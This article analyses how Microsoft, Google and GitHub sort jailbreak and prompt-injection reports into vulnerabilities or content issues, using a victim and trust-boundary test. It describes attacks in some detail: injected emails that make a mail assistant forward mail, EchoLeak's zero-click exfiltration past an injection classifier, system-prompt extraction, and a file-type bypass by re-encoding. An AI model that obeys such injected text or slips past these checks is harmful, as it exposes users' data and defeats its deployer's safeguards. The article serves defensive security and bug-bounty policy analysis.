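# The victim and trust-boundary test: how AI vendors separate security vulnerabilities from self-jailbreaks

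## What the test asks and where it comes from

Companies that build AI models accept reports of security flaws from outside researchers, and many pay for them through bug bounty programs. Some reports describe a jailbreak, which is input that makes a model do what its developer or deployer trained or told it not to do. (A deployer is a business or person who offers others an AI product built on a vendor's model or platform.) Vendors accept some jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities and reject others. Many decide based on whether the attacker harmed someone other than the person prompting the model, or gained access that this person did not have.

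A self-jailbreak is when a user talks a chatbot out of its restrictions in their own session, without affecting another user's data, account or session. Under this test, it is not a vulnerability. Microsoft and Google use the term "content-related issue" for harmful or wrong model output that they handle separately from security vulnerabilities.

The test has two conditions. The victim condition holds if the attack harms someone other than the prompter. The prompter is the person whose session and permissions the model is using. The boundary condition holds if the attacker gains access to data, actions or features without authorization. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each word the test differently, but most of their decisions depend on one or both conditions.

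### Three attacks on a mail assistant

Take an assistant that can read and send its user's mail.

In case (a), the user persuades the assistant to write something the vendor trained it to refuse, such as a threatening letter. The letter stays on the user's screen.

In case (b), a stranger sends the user an email containing an instruction to forward the past month's mail to the stranger's address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the stranger's email and forwards the mail as instructed.

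In case (c), the user tells the assistant to open a colleague's mailbox, and it does.

| | Who wrote the hostile text | Whose session | Who suffers harm | Victim condition | Boundary condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Forbidden letter | The user | The user's | Nobody else | Fails | Fails |
| (b) Stranger's email | The stranger | The user's | The user | Fails if read literally | Holds |
| (c) Colleague's mailbox | The user | The user's | The colleague | Holds | Holds |

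Most people would call case (b) the plainest attack of the three, but the person who loses their mail is the prompter, so under a literal reading of the victim condition, the report would be rejected. The condition gives the expected answer only if one compares the victim with the author of the hostile text instead of the owner of the session. The boundary condition applies without this change, because the stranger now has mail they had no right to.

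Case (c) depends on how the employer connected the assistant to the mail server. If the assistant signs in as the user, the server will block access to the colleague's mailbox, whatever the user persuades the model to try. The attack works only if the assistant has wider permissions than the user, for instance through an account that can search everybody's mail. If the colleague had already shared the mailbox with the user, the request crosses no boundary.

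With small changes to case (a), either condition can be met without the other. If the user has the assistant send the threatening letter to a former partner from the user's own account, someone else is harmed, but the user was allowed to send mail. If the user instead talks the assistant into switching on a feature that the employer had disabled, the user has gained something without authorization, but it is hard to identify a victim.

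### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Security researchers call the technique in case (b) prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traced it to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary separated the two. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows that text as an instruction.

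That is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places hostile instructions in content the system reads, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI calls it "third party prompt injection". In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the hostile instructions, as in cases (a) and (c).

Sources disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes a jailbreak as a specific kind of "direct prompting attack", while Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected that an earlier edition of NIST's report wrongly made jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection. One reason for the disagreement is that "jailbreak" describes what the model ends up doing and "injection" describes how the text reached it, so one attack can be both. Neither label determines whether a report passes the test; for example, cases (a) and (c) are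 both direct injections, but only (c) passes.

A trust boundary separates them. This is a line between parties or components with different permissions, where a system should check what passes. Programs that operate across such a line caused trouble long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write there so that it could update a file of usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

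Hardy explained that the compiler ran with authority from both the user and the company and had no way to keep the two apart. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate permissions that someone tricks into using them for a person who lacks them. Case (c) closely follows the Tymshare story, since the user supplies a name and the assistant opens it with the employer's wider permissions. In case (b), a stranger gets the assistant to use the user's own permissions.

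Tymshare's engineers first tried a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. This would have blocked a request to open the billing file on the user's authority. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file grew to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and authorize the program to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a file name.

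David C doubts that any repair will work as completely for a language model. A model only predicts the next token from a sequence of tokens, and nothing in it enforces a difference between instructions and data. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit the damage instead. One rule he passes on, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, the assistant in case (b) could not have forwarded anything while reading a stranger's email. It would also be less useful, since people want an assistant to answer strangers' mail, among other things.

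### Self-XSS and the Windows boundaries

The exclusion of self-jailbreaks has a precedent in web security. Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that lets an attacker put a script into a trusted website so that it runs in another visitor's browser. In self-XSS, people run the script in their own browser, typically because someone tricked them. The Packt textbook chapter *Sandboxed and Self-XSS* gives this reliance on social engineering as the main reason most bug bounties exclude self-XSS.

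Google's *Do-it-yourself XSS* explains why the company's security team turns down reports from people who open a browser's developer tools, edit a Google page on their own screen and make it run a line of JavaScript. The team receives such reports regularly, but browsers let every user do this on every site. Google asks these reporters to list the steps by which an attacker would reach another user's data. The bounty platform HackerOne applies much the same rule across its programs by default. Under its *Core Ineligible Findings*, self-exploitation is invalid unless the finder can use it to attack a different account. Under Google's reward rules in force in February 2025, a script that runs in another user's session could earn up to $20,000, while Google did not regard the ability to put JavaScript in one's own Blogger blog as a security bug.

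The self-XSS rule covers two situations. In one, a researcher edits a page on their own screen and harms nobody. In the other, a fraudster talks a user into pasting a script, and the user loses data to someone else. Google excludes this case too, reasoning that no web application could prevent it. The first reason for exclusion, that nobody is harmed, applies easily to a self-jailbreak, but the second applies less well to a chatbot user who pastes in a stranger's text. A website can't control the developer tools in a user's browser, whereas the AI vendor's own software reads whatever the user pastes and can at least try to filter it.

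Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows are the most detailed precedent for the boundary half of the test. Microsoft (2018) released a draft in June of that year and the first full version in September to show researchers which reports would lead to a security update. According to Threatpost, Microsoft's first question in the draft was whether a flaw violates a "promise" made by a security boundary or feature it had committed to defending. In the current criteria, Microsoft refers to the "goal or intent" of the boundary or feature. The second question is whether the flaw is severe enough. Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance if both answers are yes; otherwise, by default, it will only consider the flaw for a later version of Windows.

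Microsoft defines a security boundary as a separation between the code and data of parts of a system with different levels of trust. For example, one boundary keeps users out of each other's data, and another separates logon sessions. Microsoft recognizes only the boundaries it has named, and it explicitly excludes the line between an administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Administrators can already disable security features and uninstall updates, so Microsoft does not claim to defend the kernel against them.

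Microsoft ranks what it calls defense-in-depth features below security boundaries. These features make attacks harder but have limits built into their design. One example is User Account Control, which requires consent before a system-wide change. Microsoft considers bypassing it no direct risk by itself, because the attacker still needs a flaw in a security boundary or a trick such as social engineering. Microsoft therefore does not issue security updates for such bypasses by default.

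Under this scheme, a model's trained refusals are defense in depth. They reduce how often the model produces forbidden text, but nobody can guarantee that they will prevent it every time. The mail server's permission check in case (c), by contrast, is a security boundary. A vendor that reasons this way can admit that determined users will always find new jailbreaks and still consistently maintain that its security has held.

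GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, applies similar reasoning to its cloud services. It gives each user root access (full control) inside their own codespace, a development machine that GitHub hosts. GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* rules out payment for reports of that access, but a route from one user's codespace into another's is in scope. GitHub also lets customers turn off some features, such as wikis, and regards the off switch as "more of a convenience than a hard security boundary". For the employee who talks the mail assistant into using a disabled feature, the boundary condition likewise depends on whether the vendor meant the switch as a boundary, which an outside researcher may have no way to know.

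### The case for excluding attacks on oneself

The Microsoft engineer Raymond Chen has answered many reports of this kind in his column on the company's developer blog. In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2023), he discusses a report that someone could make a program run a command by editing a configuration file in a user's profile. Chen asks of every report who the attacker is, who the victim is, and what the attacker has gained. Only the user or an administrator can edit that file. If the user edits it, the attacker and the victim are the same person, who could already run the command by putting it in the Startup folder. An administrator who edits it gains nothing either, because administrators already have power over every user.

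Chen's questions also apply easily to case (b), because he compares the victim with the attacker, regardless of whose session the attack ran in.

Another of Chen's Microsoft columns, *Reporting on what you could do once you get to the other side ...* (2020), contains a harder version of the argument. A finder had reported that a program would load a malicious file if someone planted it in a Windows system directory, where only administrators can write. When Microsoft objected, the finder replied that attackers obtain administrator rights easily. Chen answered that this makes no difference, because an administrator can switch off any defense added to the program, so a fix would not limit what the attacker could do.

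In its strongest form, the argument is that people who attack only themselves gain nothing they did not already have, and that fixing the product would take nothing away from them. Reviewing attacks without victims also leaves staff less time for attacks that have them. Google says about 90 percent of submissions have little or no practical significance for product security.

The argument works only if someone has compared what the attacker could do before and after the attack. An early Microsoft reply shows how it can fail. According to ITPro Today's *Win32 Shatter Attack and the Laptop of the Month*, a programmer named Paget showed that a program could use ordinary Windows messages to gain elevated system privileges. A Microsoft representative answered that the attacker must already have got a program running on the machine, and so had already crossed a security boundary. But a program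 running with an ordinary user's rights has far less control than one with system privileges. Microsoft's current severity table for Windows lists a low-privilege local user acquiring an administrator's rights as an "Important" elevation of privilege.

Jailbreaks raise a different difficulty. A user who edits a configuration file could have run the command anyway, but one who gets a model to write working malware may have been unable to write it alone. That user has then gained something, though not another person's data or permissions. NIST has a separate category for this, "misuse enablement", alongside attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. I think the exclusion means that a different team handles such cases, and it cannot establish that they are harmless.

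### Classification, reward and repair

A vendor that receives a report has to decide separately whether to call it a vulnerability, whether to pay for it and whether to fix it. People who write about a rejected report often treat these as one decision.

Chen gave a clear example in a column published by Microsoft (2013). A finder had discovered that putting a file with a particular name in a particular directory would later force a reboot, but only administrators could write to that directory. Chen thanked the finder and promised a fix, but said the problem was not a security vulnerability. Conversely, Microsoft's *MSRC Glossary* uses the term "No-Action CVEs" for vulnerabilities that have an identifier in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, but need no immediate action, typically because the impact is minimal or nobody could exploit them in practice.

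Vendors have separate rules for paying for reports. Google's standard reward was $500 for security issues that are not technical vulnerabilities, such as an employee accidentally sharing a confidential document publicly. For some reports of incorrect or insufficient documentation, it gave public credit but no money. Microsoft runs bounty programs for many of the defense-in-depth features that it does not promise to repair through security updates. By contrast, GitHub will not pay for reports that its image proxy can make requests to external services, but it is working to harden the proxy, which fetches pictures for display on GitHub's pages.

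GitHub's rule for its AI assistant Copilot likewise determines which reports earn a reward. A report that only shows untrusted content influencing Copilot's output doesn't qualify. The finder must demonstrate a concrete security impact, such as exposure of another customer's data or an action that skips a required confirmation. The rule doesn't prevent GitHub from fixing problems that earn no reward.

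Even a single company can fail to keep the three decisions separate. In June 2026 Slashdot, relaying an article in The Register, described a dispute over "ConfigConfusion", an alleged flaw in a Google Cloud tool. The researcher, O'Leary, said that it let a user with limited rights take ownership of an organization's whole cloud account. According to this second-hand report, a Google representative first replied "Nice catch!", but the company later declared that there was no vulnerability and therefore nothing to fix or reward, even though its tracking system still listed the issue as accepted and high-priority.

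## Microsoft: a severity table built on harm to another user

Microsoft uses a published table called a bug bar to decide whether a report about its AI products describes a vulnerability and how severe it is. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an earlier version inside the company as a machine-learning supplement to the bug bar for ordinary software. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports from outside researchers, introduced its own version in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023).

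That version had three categories. In inference manipulation, an attacker changes the model's response to a particular request without changing the model itself. In model manipulation, the attacker tampers with the model during training. In inferential information disclosure, the attacker infers confidential information, such as a training record, from the model's answers.

Microsoft classifies prompt injection as inference manipulation. In July 2024, the host of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) asked Microsoft's Andrew Paverd whether people should submit the kind of screenshots they were posting on social media, showing what they had made an AI say. Paverd gave a qualified yes, explaining that what matters under the bug bar is the injection's effect, for instance whether it lets someone harm other users.

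### When a prompt injection counts

These rows of the bug bar are the most relevant to the test. The third column is an interpretation and does not appear in Microsoft's table.

| Attack | What the attacker achieves | Who loses by it | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Takes another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, without a click | Another user | Critical |
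| Prompt injection | The same, after one or more clicks | Another user | Important |
| Prompt injection | Influences the model's output | Anyone who relies on the output | Content-related issue |
| Model stealing | Copies a confidential model | The model's owner | Critical |
| Input extraction | Obtains another user's confidential input | Another user | Important |
| Prompt extraction | Obtains the system prompt | The deployer, if anyone | Not a vulnerability |

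The stranger's email in case (b) falls under "another user's data" because Microsoft means a user other than the attacker, and the stranger has taken someone else's mail. Case (c), in which an employee gets the assistant to open a colleague's mailbox, would also rate Critical on this reading, because the colleague does not have to click anything. The forbidden letter in case (a) is a content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses separately under its principles for responsible AI.

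The two variants of case (a) do not fit the first two rows. A user who has the assistant send a threatening letter to a former partner takes nobody's data and acts only on their own behalf. The partner is harmed, but the report can be at most a content-related issue. An employee who persuades the assistant to enable a disabled feature does not access another user's data or use another user's permissions either. Microsoft reserves the right to classify anything outside the table at its discretion, so such a report could still succeed, but the finder cannot predict that from the table. In effect, a prompt injection has to meet both conditions of the test: there is another user, and the attacker obtains that user's data or uses that user's permissions.

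This excludes some attacks that clearly have victims. In David C's example, a job candidate hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's tool will recommend an interview. The text runs in the recruiter's session, and the recruiter and the other applicants lose out. If the tool only writes a recommendation, the candidate has only influenced the model's output, so the attack is a content-related issue. If the tool also sends the invitation, the candidate has arguably made it perform a privileged action on the recruiter's behalf, and the same hidden text could rate Critical. The rating therefore depends on what the deployer has connected to the model, which the candidate may not know.

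A likely reason for the rule is that a manipulated recommendation is harder to demonstrate than stolen mail, because it looks much like an ordinary mistake. Models give wrong answers without anyone's interference, and a security team that accepted every wrong answer with a suspicious cause would have many to investigate.

Microsoft rates direct and indirect injection the same way, but indirect injection is more likely to meet the requirement of harm to another user. An attacker who plants instructions in an email is already targeting someone else, while direct injection reaches another person's data only in situations like case (c). Microsoft (2025) lists indirect injection among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it.

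Microsoft accepts both kinds of attack as vulnerabilities, so the number of clicks affects only the severity. It treats the ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy the attack is. According to SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, Microsoft gave its highest rating to a Copilot flaw that required the victim to click a link, although the table would suggest a rating of Important.

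### What the Copilot bounty pays

Microsoft decides separately whether to pay for a report, but it starts from the same severity ratings. Under its *Copilot Bounty Program*, as revised in April 2026, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot must rate at least Moderate to qualify. Microsoft says prompt injections "that do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker" typically earn nothing. This is the victim condition, which again requires the victim to be someone other than the attacker.

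The same list includes attempts to leak the system prompt, cases where the model only pretends to run code, and content-related issues. Researchers can still report content-related issues through the security portal by selecting "AI derived harm". Copilot uses OpenAI models, and Microsoft asks researchers to report vulnerabilities in those models directly to OpenAI.

For inference manipulation, the awards in that edition ranged from $250 to $8,000, depending on the severity of the flaw and the quality of the report:

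| Report quality | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $5,000 | $2,500 | $500 |
| Low | $2,000 | $1,250 | $250 |

The bug bar has no Moderate outcome for prompt injection, so the last column would apply only if Microsoft lowered a report's severity rating, for instance because the attack was hard to carry out.

Microsoft's awards for inference manipulation used to be much higher, ranging from $4,000 to $30,000 in November 2024. By April 2026, the maximum was still $30,000 for conventional flaws such as code injection, and it was $20,000 for improper access control. A researcher who gets Copilot to reveal another user's files might describe the flaw as either model manipulation or improper access control. Microsoft pays the highest single award a submission qualifies for, so the researcher has good reason to argue for access control.

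Microsoft used similar terms for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work accounts, during a hacking event in February and March 2026. Participants could earn $1,250 to $8,000 for inference manipulation. Microsoft again excluded attacks that did not affect other users, and also excluded security flaws in agents that users had built themselves.

### Stolen models and leaked system prompts

The table also covers harm to the company that owns the model. Microsoft rates the theft of a model as Critical if its design or weights are confidential. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behavior.) This rating applies even though other users lose nothing.

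The boundary condition explains model theft better than the victim condition does. The attacker obtains confidential property without permission, and the severity depends on how confidential the model is. Stealing a model classed as "General" is Important, and stealing a public one is Low. Microsoft takes these data classes from its bug bar for online services. The victim condition could also cover model theft if the vendor counted as a victim, but then it would be hard to explain why an embarrassing jailbreak, which can also harm the vendor, does not count as a vulnerability.

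Even the boundary condition applies only loosely here. In Microsoft's own example, the attacker builds a functionally equivalent copy of a model using only its responses. The attacker may have had permission to ask every question and read every answer. No single request crosses a boundary, and the attacker gains something unauthorized only by combining the answers. If someone instead copied the weights from a misconfigured storage account, Microsoft would use its ordinary definition of information disclosure.

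The system prompt, which contains the instructions a deployer gives the model before the conversation begins, is also something its owner may want to keep private. In the 2024 edition of the bug bar, Microsoft marked system prompt extraction "Not in scope" for every class of data, however confidential, and it still does not treat this as a vulnerability in the current edition.

According to TecnetOne's summary, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, does not consider exposure of a system prompt a vulnerability in itself. The danger arises if the prompt contains sensitive data or if the deployer relies on it to enforce permissions. People can also infer many of the rules by talking to the model and observing what it refuses. A system prompt is therefore a poor place for a secret, and a vendor that doesn't pay for reports of prompt disclosure avoids giving deployers false assurance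 that a secret is safe there.

But OWASP's exceptions matter, for example when a deployer puts a database password into the system prompt and a user extracts it. Read literally, Microsoft's row covers this case too. The researcher would have to base the report on the boundary condition instead of prompt extraction, by showing that the password opens something the user was not allowed to access.

Microsoft also rates the theft of some user secrets as less serious than the theft of its own. Getting the model to reveal part of another user's confidential input is rated Important, one level below stealing a confidential model. The same attack might also count as a prompt injection that takes another user's data without that user clicking anything, which is rated Critical. Microsoft does not explain which row has priority.

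Some of the people the table protects may not be users. In the 2024 edition, Microsoft gave a severity rating of Important to reconstructing confidential training records from a model's answers, and Moderate to determining whether a particular confidential record was in the training data. The person described in the record may never have used the product, so "someone other than the attacker" is a more accurate term for the victim than "another user".

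### The poisoning row that Microsoft removed

For model manipulation, by contrast, the 2024 edition had a row in which the rating depended only on who the victim was. It covered poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model through its training data, code or settings, for example by adding records that teach the model to misbehave whenever it receives a particular input.

Microsoft rated poisoning Critical if people used the model to make decisions that affected other users, or to generate content that other users saw directly. It rated the same technique Low if the decisions affected only the attacker, or if only the attacker saw the content.

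A Low rating earned no money, but it still meant that Microsoft recognized a vulnerability. If the same person had got the same output with a prompt, Microsoft would have called it a content-related issue. The difference makes some sense under the boundary condition, because a user may prompt a model but normally has no right to alter its training. Poisoning therefore crosses a boundary even if nobody else notices.

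The difference is harder to explain when other people see the output. In 2024, Microsoft classified showing other users manipulated content by poisoning a model as a Critical vulnerability, but showing them the same content through an injected instruction, such as one planted in an email, as only a content-related issue. Poisoning can affect everyone who uses the model, while a planted email may reach one reader. That justifies a lower rating for the email, but perhaps not leaving it unrated.

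Microsoft does not publish a revision history for the bug bar, but it does for the Copilot bounty. On September 16, 2025, it removed model manipulation from the bounty's awards to align them with the bug bar, so it must have removed the category from the bug bar by then. Microsoft gave no further reason. The 2024 edition of the bug bar already placed direct changes to a finished model's weights under the ordinary definition of tampering. Researchers who find a case of poisoning now presumably have to use such general definitions or rely on Microsoft's discretion.

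The wording of the bounty changed in a similar direction. In November 2024 Microsoft excluded prompt injections used for decisions that "only affect the attacker" or for content that only the attacker saw, wording close to that of the poisoning row. A researcher could have argued that an injection was eligible because its output appeared on someone else's screen. The later wording rules out that argument by requiring a "security impact" on someone else. The revision history lists clarifications to the exclusions in February 2025 and another update in September 2025, but doesn't show which one introduced the new phrase.

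Microsoft also tightened its rule on system prompts. In 2024 it excluded cases in which the model "supposedly" leaked its prompt, grouping them with hallucinations (output the model has made up). That wording may have left room for a researcher who could prove the leaked text was genuine. By April 2026 Microsoft excluded any attack intended to leak the prompt, even if the leaked text was genuine.

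### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak attack passes the test most clearly. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their organization's mail and documents. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how an outsider without an account could steal data by sending one crafted email.

Before answering, Copilot searches for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An email from a stranger could therefore end up in the same prompt as confidential documents. The attacker's email contained instructions for the model.

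The attacker then needed a way to get the data out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, recognized a pattern he had seen in a dozen other products, in which injected instructions make the model find private data and put it into the address of a link. When the user clicks the link, the data goes to the attacker's server. EchoLeak needed no click. An image can send the data without one because the user's software fetches images automatically.

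Microsoft had a defense against each stage, and the attacker had to get around both. It screened incoming text with a classifier trained to recognize injected instructions, and it removed links from Copilot's answers. Under Microsoft's criteria for Windows, both would count as defense in depth. If an email had only slipped past the classifier and changed the tone of a summary, Microsoft would have classified it as a content-related issue under its severity table.

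The complete attack meets every part of the Critical description. An outsider wrote the hostile text, and it ran in the Copilot session of the employee who received the email, without the employee having to click anything. The employee and the organization could have lost confidential data. The attacker crossed the boundary between outsiders and the material that Copilot could read on the employee's behalf.

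Microsoft's decision matched its table. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, rated critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, a common severity scale. Microsoft's advisory described an "unauthorized attacker" who could disclose information over a network. That wording reflects the boundary condition but only implies a victim. Customers did not need to do anything, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

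The repair took longer than one might expect from the classification. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found more security issues around it in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft finalized the patch that month. Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, having waited for the complete fix because it hoped to alert other vendors whose products might have the same weakness. Gruss, who spoke for Aim, was most worried that the attack might work on other kinds of AI agents.

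### John Russell's reports on Copilot

Microsoft made the opposite decision on several reports by John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer. BleepingComputer reported the dispute on January 6, 2026, and Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) retold that article in Japanese two days later. In another secondhand account, the security company TecnetOne counts four issues, apparently because Russell had exposed Copilot's system prompt by both direct and indirect injection.

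| What Russell reported | Who wrote the hostile text | Whose session | Who suffered harm | Which boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections that exposed the system prompt | Russell | His own | Nobody else | None that Microsoft recognizes |
| A way around Copilot's restrictions on file types | Russell | His own | Nobody else | The file rule, if it counts as a boundary |
| Commands run in Copilot's isolated Linux environment | Russell | His own | Nobody else | None, if the commands stayed inside |

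Microsoft declined all of them as out of scope under its published criteria. According to Mynavi News, the company gave several possible grounds in its statement. The finder may not have crossed a security boundary, the impact may be limited to the finder's own environment, or the information obtained may be low-privilege information that Microsoft does not consider a vulnerability. Microsoft did not say which ground applied to which report, though the system prompt fits the third ground and the isolated environment fits the second.

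The decision on the system prompt follows directly from the bug bar. Russell's case could have been stronger if he had shown that an indirect injection in a stranger's document could send the prompt, or something more valuable, to that stranger. Neither account describes such a result. He seems to have shown that Copilot could follow instructions in a document, which Microsoft already accepts, and then disclose its system prompt, which Microsoft does not count as a vulnerability.

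The file restriction caused more argument. Copilot refused certain file types, but Russell found that he could re-encode a forbidden file as plain text and upload that instead. Copilot could then reconstruct and analyze the file within the session. This does look like a gain in access, because Copilot processed something its rules were supposed to keep out.

Whether the bypass meets the boundary condition depends on why Microsoft blocks those files. If the block protects Microsoft's servers or other customers, a way around it could be serious, and Russell would need to show what a forbidden file can do once it is inside. If the block only keeps unsupported formats out of the chat, he gained little by evading it. Raymond Chen's comparison of what an attacker could do before and after the attack would help settle this. According to the published accounts, Russell got Copilot to analyze his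 own file in his own session.

According to Mynavi News, other researchers disagreed about the case. One agreed that the file bypass was a vulnerability. Others attributed it to insufficient input validation, meaning that Copilot did not properly check what users gave it. They still considered it a vulnerability but thought it wrong to demand a fix for each instance. Their diagnosis does not settle whether Microsoft should have accepted the report, because its bounty program has an "Improper Input Validation" category that pays up to $8,000 if the consequences are severe enough.

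Another objection to Russell was David C's general point about prompt injection, that language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. This may well explain how Russell obtained the system prompt, but it is less convincing as a defense of the file restriction. A program that checks file types before the model receives the files is ordinary software, and its developers can decide whether it should also inspect encoded text.

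Russell answered that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, rejected the inputs that Copilot accepted. If so, Microsoft could probably have blocked them too, but that doesn't settle whether accepting them was a vulnerability. The comparison also doesn't show whether the difference came from the models or the software around them, which matters for the bounty because Microsoft refers researchers who find flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. According to HackingPassion, a personal blog, Microsoft switched on Claude models by default in Copilot for most business customers on January 7, the day after BleepingComputer's article.

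One participant in the debate described a case that is a harder test of Microsoft's position than Russell's own reports. Copilot behaved erratically and crashed when it read instructions that someone had hidden in a Word document. If an attacker sent that document to a colleague, the instructions would run in the colleague's session and the colleague would lose the use of the assistant, so there would be a victim other than the attacker. The report would probably still fail because of the type of harm. The attacker would not obtain any data or perform any privileged action, and Microsoft excludes denial of service from the Copilot bounty.

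In April 2025, the Dutch company Eye Security found a way to run commands with system-level access in Copilot Enterprise's Python sandbox, an isolated environment where Copilot runs code for its users. Windows Report's *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched* (2025) calls the flaw critical. Microsoft fixed it but rated it only medium and paid no bounty.

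Eye Security gained more privileges inside the sandbox than an ordinary user was supposed to have. As far as the two accounts show, Russell ran commands in an environment that Microsoft had isolated for that purpose and did not get out or reach another user's session. If so, Microsoft applied the boundary condition consistently, because it acted on an unauthorized privilege gain without a proven victim and declined a report that showed neither a privilege gain nor a victim. This would be easier to check if Microsoft had published an explanation for each of Russell's reports.

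According to Mynavi News, BleepingComputer concluded that the researchers and Microsoft defined "vulnerability" differently. For the researchers, a risk was enough, whereas Microsoft required a clear breach of a security boundary. Mynavi News also took Microsoft to mean that anything without a concrete exploit is unavoidable AI behavior, which goes further than the statement it quotes. Microsoft referred to boundaries, impact and the value of the information, and a company can reject a report on those grounds while believing that its engineers could prevent the behavior.

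The dispute does not seem to have changed Microsoft's general approach. In May 2026, as more vulnerabilities were being found in all kinds of software, Microsoft (2026) announced that for the time being it was "not changing our bug bar" or its criteria for when a flaw requires a fix.

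## Google: rules that name a victim, and reports with a victim that it declined

Google's rules for AI bug reports refer to a "victim" where Microsoft refers to other users. The rules belong to the AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outside researchers who find flaws in Google's AI products, including Gemini, its family of AI models and assistants. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced the program on October 6, 2025.

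Google had paid for some AI reports since 2023 under a program for abuse risks. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google fixes security vulnerabilities, but it often keeps a feature that people can abuse and adds protections around it. Researchers could not always tell which kind of problem an AI flaw was. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google security managers Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett admitted the scope of the AI rewards "wasn't always clear". The new program has a single reward table for security vulnerabilities and abuse risks.

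### The eight categories

The attack descriptions in the table below come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and the category names and smaller reward caps come from Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000*. The third column is an interpretation.

| Category | What the attacker achieves | Who loses by it | Highest base reward |
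|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data | The victim | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | The user | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting HTML on a Google-branded site where other users see it, with no warning that a user wrote it | Visitors to the site | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Copies a model's parameters | Google | $5,000 |
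| Context manipulation | Lastingly manipulates a victim's AI environment | The victim | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Extracts other data, presumably less sensitive | Whoever owns the data | Under $5,000 |
| Unauthorized usage | Enables server-side features without authorization | Google | Under $5,000 |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops the service for someone else | The other user | Under $5,000 |

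Google pays the highest awards for flagship products, which include Google Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications. A rogue action in a standard product, such as the coding agent Jules, earns at most $15,000. VPNHub's *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* lists $100 as the lowest reward, for denial of service in a standard product. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise a single award to $30,000.

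Google's rules for rogue actions, data exfiltration, context manipulation and cross-user denial of service all require a victim other than the attacker. The stranger's email in case (b) therefore qualifies, and so does the colleague's mailbox in case (c) if the mail is sensitive. Rogue actions must also have "a clear security impact", so a report of an attack that only adds a harmless entry to someone's calendar might earn no reward.

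The model theft and unauthorized usage categories protect Google itself. A researcher can earn a reward in either by meeting the boundary condition, without showing harm to any user. The case of the employee who talks an assistant into using a disabled feature fitted no row in Microsoft's table, but it might qualify here if the feature runs on Google's servers and Google restricts who may use it.

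Google offers four times as much for reports of attacks that change a victim's data as for reports of model theft, while Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model as severely as the theft of another user's mail. Reward amounts are only a rough measure of severity, since a company may also pay more for the attacks it most wants researchers to look for.

The press disagreed about whether the program covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek reported that Google had excluded both prompt injections and jailbreaks, while TechRadar listed prompt injections among the vulnerabilities it covers. Particle News gave an example that helps explain the disagreement, in which Google would reward an indirect injection that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home. As at Microsoft, the researcher has to show what the injection achieves.

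### The "own session" reason

Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback functions in its products, not through the reward program. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains the reasons for an earlier version of this exclusion. By then, Google had received more than 140 generative AI reports, and about one in six had led a product team to make a change.

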